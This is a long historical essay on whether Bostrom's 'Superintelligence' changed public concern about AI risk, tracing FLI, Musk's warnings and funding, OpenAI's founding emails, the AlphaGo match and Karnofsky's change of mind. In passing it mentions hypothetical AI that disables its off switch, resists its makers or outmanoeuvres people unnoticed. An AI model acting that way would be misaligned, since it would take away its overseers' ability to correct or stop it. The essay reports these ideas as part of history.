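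The number of signatories is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many of them feared a catastrophe. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could honestly sign, since hardly anyone in AI opposes building systems that do what their users want. Tegmark intended this, and he compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. The letter did make it respectable for AI researchers to work on safety, including the safety of very advanced systems, as FLI had set out to do ten months earlier.

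A more dramatic letter overshadowed it in the summer of 2015, when Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The press covered that letter as another warning about AI, though it was not about machines escaping human control. Even Nerlich mistakenly places it at the beginning of the year, which is when the Puerto Rico letter appeared.

### What was in place before July 2014

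Before Bostrom's book went on sale, FLI had its five founders, money from Tallinn and the goal of making safety research mainstream. It had also published its article and made contact with Russell, who had told GiveWell in February that a retreat for researchers was the way to begin. Tegmark doesn't say when he decided to hold a conference, but in his account the decision follows directly from the article and FLI's launch.

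Bostrom's institute, FHI, gave practical help through its staff, who would have been there without the book. The research priorities that accompanied the letter were largely the work of Russell, Tegmark and a few volunteers. One of the most active volunteers, Daniel Dewey, was a research fellow at FHI and had given Bostrom detailed comments on the book's manuscript.

The book's own contribution came through Musk. Tegmark recalls that FLI noticed Musk on 2 August 2014, when he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. They spoke by phone a few weeks later, and Musk agreed to join FLI's advisory board and come to Puerto Rico, where he promised to pay for a programme of research grants. Before that, FLI had no funder for one, and government agencies had given essentially nothing to this kind of work.

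If Musk had never recommended Superintelligence, most of the same researchers would probably still have met that winter and signed a similar letter, but they would have had little money for the research projects they listed. Tegmark might also have reached Musk another way. Musk had already spoken about the dangers of AI on television in June, and Bostrom thanks him in the book's acknowledgments, so the two had been discussing the subject before Musk recommended the book to his followers.

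## Elon Musk's warnings before and after he read the book

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave *Superintelligence* its most visible endorsement when he recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. He had already been worried about AI for about two years but had said very little in public. If the book turned him into a campaigner, it deserves credit for much of the attention he drew to AI risk. But he might have spoken up anyway, in which case much of that attention would have come without the book.

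### What Hassabis told Musk in 2012

Musk met Demis Hassabis in 2012 at a conference organised by Peter Thiel, who had invested in SpaceX and DeepMind, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*. The biographer Walter Isaacson describes what followed in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023). Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

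Isaacson published this story eleven years later, and both men may have polished it by then. But in June 2014, before he recommended the book, Musk gave the same reason for investing, so he didn't invent it later to look far-sighted.

Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind is better evidence of how seriously he took the danger. At the end of 2013 he heard about the planned purchase, and he and Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to prevent it. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis on Skype. According to Isaacson, Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive. The attempt, which failed, came about half a year before the book was published.

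The remark about Page also shows that Musk feared both that AI might escape everyone's control and that the wrong person might control it. He seldom separated these fears. *Book Review*, the review of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, asks whether some of Musk's concern was specific to Google.

### The argument with Larry Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. A few weeks after talking to Hassabis, Musk told Page about DeepMind, which may have helped to interest Google in the company. Musk later tried to stop Google from acquiring it. According to Isaacson, Musk also brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night conversations with Page, who dismissed his concerns.

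The best-known of these arguments took place at one of Musk's birthday parties in California's Napa Valley. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace people or make them extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes a harsher version that Musk later told a court, in which Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as the AI survived.

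Accounts differ on when this happened. Isaacson puts it at Musk's party in 2013. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the New York Times, puts it at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. Musk testified that his concerns crystallised in a 2015 meeting with Page, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

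The date matters because Musk could have taken his position from Bostrom if the argument happened in 2015, but hardly if it happened in 2013. Musk and Page may well have had much the same argument several times. Musk's attempt to block the sale at the end of 2013 makes little sense unless he already distrusted Page's attitude to AI, so their disagreement probably predates the book, whichever party the guests are remembering.

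### From the Terminator to the utility function

Musk's first widely reported warning came in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 17 June 2014. He said he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI company, to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not to make money, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. When the interviewers asked what the danger was, he mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but he said he didn't know what anyone could do about it. He said the people who built the machines in the film hadn't expected that outcome, and added, quoting Monty Python, that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. He also said that people couldn't escape to Mars, because the AI would follow them there.

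Musk already had the idea of a catastrophe that nobody intends, but he had no account of how one would happen. On 9 July, Maureen Dowd repeated his warning in her New York Times column, *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014). *Superintelligence* had been on sale in Britain for six days, and Musk had not yet recommended it.

Musk tweeted about the book on 2 or 3 August 2014, depending on the time zone. He called it worth reading and AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

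In June Musk had used a film to illustrate the danger, but by October he was describing the same mechanism as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported on 9 October that he had warned that a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement", even one as mundane as a spam filter, could have a very bad effect if its "utility function" was detrimental to humanity.

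Later that month Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," which most of the press reported. CSER published the remark at length, including the rest of the joke, that in the stories a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but fails.

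The joke is about people who trust their safeguards too much, as is much of Bostrom's book. But someone could have made it after seeing a few horror films, without reading the book, and the call for regulation owes little to Bostrom, who was mainly concerned with making the machine itself safe.

### Where the new words came from

The change in Musk's remarks between June and October is the best evidence that reading the book affected him. But there are only a few remarks to compare, and one was an improvised answer on television.

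Musk could also have found the new terms outside *Superintelligence*. In August he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Barrat's book, which argues that AI could end the human era, came out the year before Bostrom's and drew heavily on Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Musk was also talking to people who used these terms every day. He spoke to FLI by phone within weeks of the tweet, and by late October he had joined CSER's advisory board. Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence*, so he may have heard parts of the argument, or read them in draft, well before August, and there is no clear date when he first learned of the book.

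The technical language did not entirely replace Musk's older language. Roytburg reports that when Musk testified in 2026, he told the jury he wanted a *Star Trek* outcome and not a *Terminator* one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also compared AI to a very smart child, whom parents can teach to be honest and good but nobody can control once it grows up. This comparison is closer to Bostrom's concern with a machine's goals than anything Musk said in June 2014, but it contains none of the vocabulary he used in October 2014.

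### How much the book added to his reach

People shared or favourited the August tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's article *Elon Musk*. Headline writers there and at Defense One, which published Pasick's article, mentioned the comparison with nuclear weapons but not Bostrom, who was named only in the text. Musk could have made that comparison without reading the book.

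The book did give reporters more to follow up. After the CNBC interview they could only discuss films, but after the tweet they could look up an Oxford professor with a long argument and a research institute. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that Tech Times and Business Insider had both written about how few research centres were studying the problem, and had both named FHI and CSER. Musk's fame would have brought readers to the subject in any case, but the book made them more likely to find an argument about it.

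### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015, after the conference in Puerto Rico, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI safe. The first large payments, about $7 million, went to researchers that summer, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. Part of the gift went toward a centre led by Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended.

Musk's gift was tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI. In the week of the grants, Nate Soares of MIRI told a panel in Washington that the world spent billions of dollars and thousands of person-years annually on making AI more capable, and very little on making it conform to human goals. Robert Atkinson, who ran the think tank hosting the panel, accused some of the other panelists of Luddism. Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that anyone would soon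 combine a machine's separate skills into a general one. But Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" and said that society couldn't leave the matter to them.

Apart from the tweet itself, Musk's gift is the step he took in these years that the book best explains. Before August 2014 he had put money into AI companies to watch them. Afterwards he funded research on controlling AI, which Bostrom had argued was urgent and neglected. According to Tegmark, the tweet also brought Musk to FLI's attention. It may have done the same at CSER, whose notice of 5 August describes Bostrom as a board member but Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk probably joined the board soon afterwards.

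FLI might have found him without the tweet. He had said on national television that he was worried about AI and didn't know what to do about it, which gave a new institute on the subject reason to contact him. Jaan Tallinn, FLI's first donor, had also invested in DeepMind and could probably have arranged an introduction. Without the book, Musk might well have given money to AI safety research eventually, but he seems unlikely to have promised $10 million by January 2015.

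### What Altman and Musk wrote to each other

Some of the OpenAI founders' private correspondence is public. Musk sued the company in 2024, saying it had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released during the dispute.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

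A month later Altman sent a plan. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people, try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest version of the future. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and when it was unclear what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide. Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* also shows that Altman planned to publish a letter about regulation once the laboratory was running, and was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied on 24 June, "Agree on all".

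These dates undermine Musk's account of how OpenAI began. He testified in 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". If Page said it at the party in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. The insult could have prompted Musk to act only if Page had made it earlier, and even then, Altman made the proposal in the emails. Isaacson, however, writes that Musk turned to Altman after making no progress with President Obama.

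By November Altman and Musk were working out the details. Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published to embarrass him, Musk doubted that a pure non-profit was the best structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. He also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million.

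Musk and Altman each drafted an opening for the announcement in December. Both wrote about benefiting humanity and not letting a few people concentrate the power of AI, and neither mentioned danger. Musk explained that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people, so the omission may have been tactical. But his private emails also stress the concentration of power. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. That April, replying to Mark Zuckerberg's charge that his fears were hysterical, he wrote that people should approach AI with caution and make sure no one company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

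### Whether OpenAI came from the book

Musk had recommended the book in 2014 and Altman had recommended it earlier in 2015, but neither mentions it or Bostrom in the released emails from 2015. Although the book describes the fear of one project getting far ahead of the rest, Musk could have come to that fear without Bostrom, since he had known DeepMind's founders and Page for years.

Musk and Altman's remedy also fits the book badly. According to Isaacson, they concluded over dinner that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by large corporations, because the systems would keep one another in check. This makes sense if the danger is a tyrant, but if the danger is a machine that nobody knows how to control, giving the technology to more people creates more chances for somebody to get it wrong.

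On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is withheld in the court papers raised this objection with Musk by sending him Scott Alexander's essay on whether AI should be open. Alexander was worried about a sudden, or "hard", takeoff. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to Musk that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should share in the benefits but that it was fine not to share the science, though openness helped with recruiting in the meantime. Musk answered only "Yup". If Bostrom's argument had been guiding Musk, he might have been expected to raise the problem himself before OpenAI launched.

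OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, offered a less flattering explanation at the trial. He suggested that Musk's concerns about AI grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge, though he didn't attack the concerns themselves, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he had met Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Isaacson's account of the meeting quotes only Musk. The jury rejected Musk's suit, Tabios (2026) reported in May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

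Savitt was paid to make Musk look selfish, but he was probably right that control mattered to Musk at least as much as safety. Musk's later explanation supports this. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI, and that the effort might have done the opposite of what he intended, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Because he wanted a rival to Google, Musk would probably have joined Altman even if Bostrom had never published the book.

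### Would Musk have spoken anyway?

On one view, Musk was already persuaded of the risk, and the book only gave him words and authority to express it. His stake in DeepMind, his quarrel with Page, the attempt to block DeepMind's sale and the CNBC interview all fit this view, and OpenAI mostly does too.

Musk had been persuaded of the risk from AI since 2012, but he hardly warned the public until June 2014. He then issued three widely reported warnings in under three months, starting with his recommendation of the book. Someone who thinks the book changed him can cite this sudden increase in warnings, as well as the new vocabulary and the gift.

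Google's purchase of DeepMind also explains part of the burst of warnings. Until January 2014, Musk could try to influence events privately as an investor in DeepMind and a friend of Page. After the sale he had much less influence, and speaking in public was an obvious next step. He did so in June, before he had read the book. Without the book, he would very likely have kept warning people that autumn, perhaps in the same lurid terms, but less often and with less support for his claims. He could easily still have made the "demon" remark. The clearest losses would have been the August tweet, the attention it brought to Bostrom's institute and the early money for research.

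Musk's concern was therefore independent of the book, though some of what he did about it was not. Whether his concern was independent of Bostrom is harder to judge. Hassabis is the only person reported to have alarmed him in 2012, but Musk and Bostrom had been in touch by the time the book went to press, so even the June interview may reflect Bostrom's influence. His concern was not independent of the circle, because he met Hassabis through Thiel, and both Hassabis and Thiel already had ties to Yudkowsky.

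## AlphaGo's victory in March 2016

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Until then, the public had mostly heard about powerful AI through warnings by people such as Hawking and Musk. This time, tens of millions of people watched a machine do something that most experts had thought was about ten years away. The match would have taken place without Bostrom's book. If the match alone was enough to make people worry about AI escaping human control, the book brought that public worry forward by at most about 20 months.

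### Why Go was hard, and how AlphaGo played it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A program that plays a board game looks ahead through its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible sequences. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰. No computer can search either game to the end. Chess programs stop after a certain number of moves and judge the position, largely by counting pieces, but nobody had found a simple rule for telling who is ahead in Go.

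*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind got round this with two kinds of neural network, a type of program that learns from examples. The policy network takes in the board as an image and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 29 million positions from 160,000 games, according to a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *[Link] AlphaGo*. The network then played more than a million games against versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves from games it had won. The value network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position.

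AlphaGo uses both networks to cut down the search. The policy network picks out the few moves worth exploring, and the value network removes the need to follow each one to the end of the game. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it as V = ½v + ½z, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick game played out from there. It then makes the move it has explored most, which is normally the one with the best average score.

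In *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), Stuart Russell saw nothing radically new in AlphaGo's design. Searching a tree of moves dates back to 1913, neural networks to the 1940s and reinforcement learning to the 1950s. Researchers had assumed that these standard methods wouldn't work nearly as well for Go as for chess, and that a program would have to analyze parts of the board separately, as a human player does, and then combine the results. Russell had been hoping for a program that did so, because an AI would probably need the same ability to deal with the real world. Since AlphaGo won without it, he concluded that existing techniques might be more powerful than people had thought, and said he was glad AlphaGo hadn't won all five games.

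### The match and its audience

AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, though DeepMind kept the result secret until January. Lee Sedol was a far stronger player, with 18 world titles. He lost the first three games and won the fourth. Early in the fifth, AlphaGo made what looked like a serious mistake, and Fortune (2016) reported that some people worried it would lose. Lee Sedol resigned after 280 moves. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) called the win a milestone that had come a decade early.

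The match gave people something to watch for a week, unlike Hawking's BBC interview or Musk's remark about summoning a demon. Tens of millions of people in China watched the games live, according to Google, and a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. Americans searched the web for the rules of Go, and South Koreans bought Go boards. The story made the front page of the New York Times.

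Much of the interest in the match was curiosity about a game and a clever machine. Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of a near-apocalyptic tone in the news and pointed out that the player described as the world's best ranked fifth on one common list. AlphaGo was a poor illustration of AI risk because it did what its makers wanted, which was to win at Go, and nobody at DeepMind lost control of it. Viewers who had never heard the argument about badly chosen goals would not have learned it from the match.

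### What the polls measured

In the week AlphaGo won, the British Science Association published a survey in which 60% of the public feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% feared that it would destroy humanity. Conn reported the survey and the match together, but the match can hardly explain the 36%, because respondents had had little or no time to absorb the result. Films about murderous robots had been appearing for decades, and headlines about Hawking and Musk for more than a year.

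On 18 March, three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) told 5,018 British adults about AlphaGo's win and asked whether AI's possibilities made them more excited or more afraid. The answers split almost evenly three ways, and none drew more than 37%, so well under half of respondents were mainly afraid, even so soon after the match. YouGov didn't ask what people were afraid of, so someone worried about losing a driving job would have counted the same as someone worried about extinction.

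In April 2017 the Korea Press Foundation surveyed 1,041 people in South Korea, in their twenties to fifties, about the "fourth industrial revolution", a slogan for the spread of AI and related technologies. SGGP News reports that 89.9% expected it to shrink the job market, up from 65.6% a year earlier, and that 76.5% worried about their own jobs, though a greater number saw the change as good for mankind. The earlier survey probably also took place after AlphaGo's match, so the 24-point rise came during a year when the government and the press constantly talked about the fourth industrial revolution. The match may have started that talk, but it doesn't explain the rise on its own.

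Some people had more drastic fears. *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study of how people experienced the match, drew on interviews with 22 participants. It found that people spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and dreaded that it might come back as a threat to their existence. Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common these feelings were.

### What South Korean newspapers wrote about

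The best evidence for separating these concerns comes from Soo-Sang Lee's *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017), which sorted 1,210 passages by subject. The passages came from 525 articles about AI published between January 2016 and June 2017 in two South Korean newspapers, one conservative and one progressive.

| Subject of the passage | Passages | Share |
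|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI, such as medicine and voice assistants | 305 | 25% |
| AlphaGo | 200 | 17% |
| Companies and their products | 180 | 15% |
| Industry, policy and education in an age of AI | 169 | 14% |
| Hopes and fears about AI in general | 97 | 8% |
| AI research | 87 | 7% |
| The future of jobs | 58 | 5% |
| Harmful side effects | 33 | 3% |
| Other, such as films and books | 81 | 7% |

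Passages about machines escaping control would mostly fall into three groups: general hopes and fears, side effects, and the 36 passages on the "AlphaGo shock" that Soo-Sang Lee counted within the AlphaGo total. These groups contain 166 passages, or 14%. The share about machines escaping control must be well below that, because the first group includes optimists such as Ray Kurzweil and the second includes biased data and criminal misuse. Newspapers wrote far more about what AI could do and who was selling it, even in the country where the match caused the greatest alarm.

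South Korean reporters were covering an event in their own country, but they took their explanation of why AI might be dangerous from people who had been giving it since 2014. Alongside Hawking's and Musk's best-known warnings, they reported Hawking's call for a world government to control AI and Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a child holding an unexploded bomb. One passage gave a version of the argument that a very capable machine might disable its off switch.

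The papers relied less on Bostrom's book itself. They most often mentioned *Rise of the Robots*, Martin Ford's account of how automation threatens jobs. The other books Soo-Sang Lee lists include James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* but not *Superintelligence*.

### National rivalry in South Korea and China

Some South Korean headlines were frightening. The South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* repeats one about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's recollection that many people spent the gloomy night after a defeat drinking. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes the loss as a humiliation in a game in which South Koreans take cultural pride. But a Nature report quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* distinguished public concern over what AI could do from a spate of headlines about South Korea falling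 behind in a crucial industry.

The government acted on the second worry. On 17 March, two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest 1 trillion won (a little under $1 billion) in AI by 2020. She said the country was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI from the AlphaGo shock before it was too late. Part of the money was for a research institute that companies such as Samsung and LG would help to fund. According to Gizmodo, the institute was reportedly already being planned, so the match probably affected the plan's timing and publicity more than its existence.

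Newspapers compared the sum with other countries' spending. The articles that Soo-Sang Lee read put America's BRAIN Initiative at $3 billion over ten years and Exobrain, South Korea's own language-AI project, at only 107 billion won. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* says the science ministry responded to the public attention with a strategy for developing the industry. Sung and Hwang (2017) record in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* that the government followed this in December with a master plan for an "intelligent information society". They credit the match with making terms such as artificial intelligence known to ordinary people.

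Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. By 31 March a Chinese team had set out to challenge the program, according to the headline of Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016). Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to small children in the town of Wuzhen, felt a sense of crisis in 2016, but about the game rather than humanity. After AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, he said in MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* that he now thought about how AI could help players. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan for the country's core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

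### What specialists concluded

In January, before the match, DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. Yudkowsky wrote that people often asked him for signs that little time was left before advanced AI, and that this was one, unlike Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A Hubski user copied the remark to that site the same month. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that people could have made the same argument when programs first won at draughts or chess. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, which no neural network of the time could do. Another commenter answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that masters both images and Go might soon master the rest.

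Yudkowsky wrote at greater length during the match, in a post that FLI republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). Commentators had thought the first games were close until near the end, but he suspected that Lee Sedol had been losing slowly all along. AlphaGo's goal was to maximise its chance of winning, and did not include territory or the margin of victory, so it did not need to build the visible early lead that people expected from a strong player.

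Yudkowsky used this to illustrate how somebody in conflict with a more capable machine might not notice anything wrong until it was too late. He said that AlphaGo wasn't hiding its strength and probably didn't know it was playing a person. He also compared its moves to the design of an air conditioner, which an eleventh-century engineer could study without seeing why it would cool a house. He expected a superintelligence to have far more surprising options in the real world than in Go, where the rules are simple and known.

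Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post, and that the close games might have been a quirk of the search method. He now thought AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", a case MIRI had not thought much about. A reader of Overcoming Bias called this nonsense and accused him of bending the facts to fit his theories. The reader thought AlphaGo was simply somewhat better than Lee Sedol and played badly once it fell behind.

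Later results support Yudkowsky's view that such a program stays near human level only briefly. Around the end of 2016, a new version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and it then beat Ke Jie by three games to none. These results don't settle whether the version that played in Seoul was far ahead of Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky's larger disagreement was with Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate about how quickly an AI could improve itself. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in five months. Yudkowsky also stressed that DeepMind had leapt ahead of everyone else with one big insight, without buying parts from the companies that already sold Go programs or trading parts with them. He took this as support for his view that a single project could outpace the rest of the world.

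Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that individual firms often make sudden gains in individual products, but that whole nations progress much more steadily because their output combines the work of many firms that learn from one another. A Go program is a narrow product, whereas an AI able to do nearly every mental task in the economy would have a range of abilities more like a nation's. Hanson therefore expected many teams to build it together, with none very far ahead. He invited his critics to collect data on software projects and show that AI was different. He thought a sudden local takeoff was possible but had received too much attention.

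AlphaGo showed that progress could be faster than experts predicted, which matters for how soon to start work on safety. Given Hanson's reply, though, the match gave little evidence about whether one general system could become far more capable than all the others.

AlphaGo's victory led some people to expect general AI sooner, which can make a distant danger seem urgent, but none of the people quoted here changed their minds about whether AI was dangerous. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told Conn that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed, but she and Russell were already working on the risk. An Oxford team quoted in the South Korean press had not expected general AI before 2040, and argued that AlphaGo had brought it forward by more than ten years. Conn found that AI researchers weren't worried about AlphaGo leading to humanity's destruction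 any time soon. Even researchers who dismissed that danger, such as Andrew Ng, were worried about jobs.

### The White House and the House of Commons

On 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the match, the White House announced four public workshops on AI. They took place between May and July in Seattle, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., and the Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. The match could have prompted the workshops, but seven weeks is a short time to arrange four events with outside hosts, so the planning may well have begun before the match.

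The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October, discussed machines that might exceed human understanding and control, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. Its sources on timing included a survey of AI researchers by Bostrom, who had helped to shape the debate about superintelligence, and the philosopher Vincent Müller.

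The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI in the same months and also reported in October. One of its witnesses was Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute, FHI. The committee criticised the government's lack of leadership, worried about whether workers had the right skills, and recommended a standing commission to examine AI's social, ethical and legal effects. AlphaGo, built by a London company, probably helped make the subject topical. But researchers who had studied AI risk for years supplied the evidence about it, and neither government treated loss of control as its main concern.

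### Would the match have been enough?

The match reached an enormous audience and did not depend on Bostrom's book, so it might have made AI risk a public subject even if the book had never appeared. If so, the book could have brought public attention forward by at most 20 months, the time from its publication in July 2014 to the match in March 2016.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that AlphaGo's victory raised concern about AI risk. The match made AI a public subject, above all in South Korea, where much interest, national rivalry and fear for jobs followed. It also made some people afraid of losing control of AI, but they seem to have interpreted the match through warnings they had already heard. Irpan (2016), who posted his thoughts after each game, noticed people reacting to the first one with comments such as "No wonder Stephen Hawking warned us about artificial intelligence".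 He objected that one win at Go was no reason to expect AGI within a few years.

Those onlookers remembered Hawking, though, and he would very probably have given his warning without *Superintelligence*. So would Musk, perhaps less often. The match could therefore still have reminded viewers of famous people's warnings. It is reasonable to estimate that, without the book, the match and those warnings together would have produced the simple public worry that AI might turn on humanity at most 20 months later.

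The public could not have learned from the five games why a machine with a harmless goal might resist its makers. They would have had to learn that from a book, article or talk. Nor did the match start the effort to organise researchers and donors, which Russell, Tegmark and Musk had begun more than a year earlier.

The match itself was independent of the book and of Bostrom. DeepMind's founders were interested in games and general learning for their own reasons, and Google paid for the work. The match had some connection to the circle, since Thiel and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind when it was small. But viewers, unlike the people who signed the Hawking article or came to Puerto Rico, needed no connection with the circle to be impressed or alarmed. The interpretation of the match as a warning was less independent, because the press took so much of it from Hawking, Musk and Bostrom.

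## What the book changed, by the account of those it reached

Hawking, Russell, Musk and DeepMind's founders were worried about AI before *Superintelligence* went on sale, and AlphaGo would have beaten Lee Sedol without it. The best evidence of what the book added comes from people who say it affected them. Their testimony is imperfect because people remember and name a famous book more easily than a conversation or a gradual change in the news. It also may not show whether the book persuaded people who weren't worried before or gave people who already were something respectable to cite. Without the book, the second group would still have worried, but they might have said less about it and found it harder to raise money.

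### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky's case is the closest to a controlled comparison, because he had already considered the argument and rejected it. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises how he came to accept it, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and found it fascinating. He saw no particular reason to assume that a powerful AI would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, and he guessed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state.

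By 2012 Karnofsky thought the main objection was that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent, which pursues goals by itself. He thought AI could instead be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Friends of his in technical jobs often found this idea natural, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to had a good explanation of why agents were likely. He published his criticisms at length that year.

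Karnofsky began to doubt that the experts had an answer after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss it. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a short review of the subject. In June, a month before the book came out in Britain, he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting a real problem and that, if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

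Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release. He thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that value alignment was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the critics' arguments compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Karnofsky says the book's publication and the reaction to it changed his mind more than anything else. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that his guess about hidden objections had been wrong.

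### What his case isolates

Karnofsky had already known the argument for seven years and was persuaded by other people's response to the book. He had treated the experts' silence as evidence against MIRI. When the book drew public criticism from some of them, the criticism was weaker than he had expected. Because he relied on expert opinion, the book's respectable reception was itself a reason for him to believe the argument.

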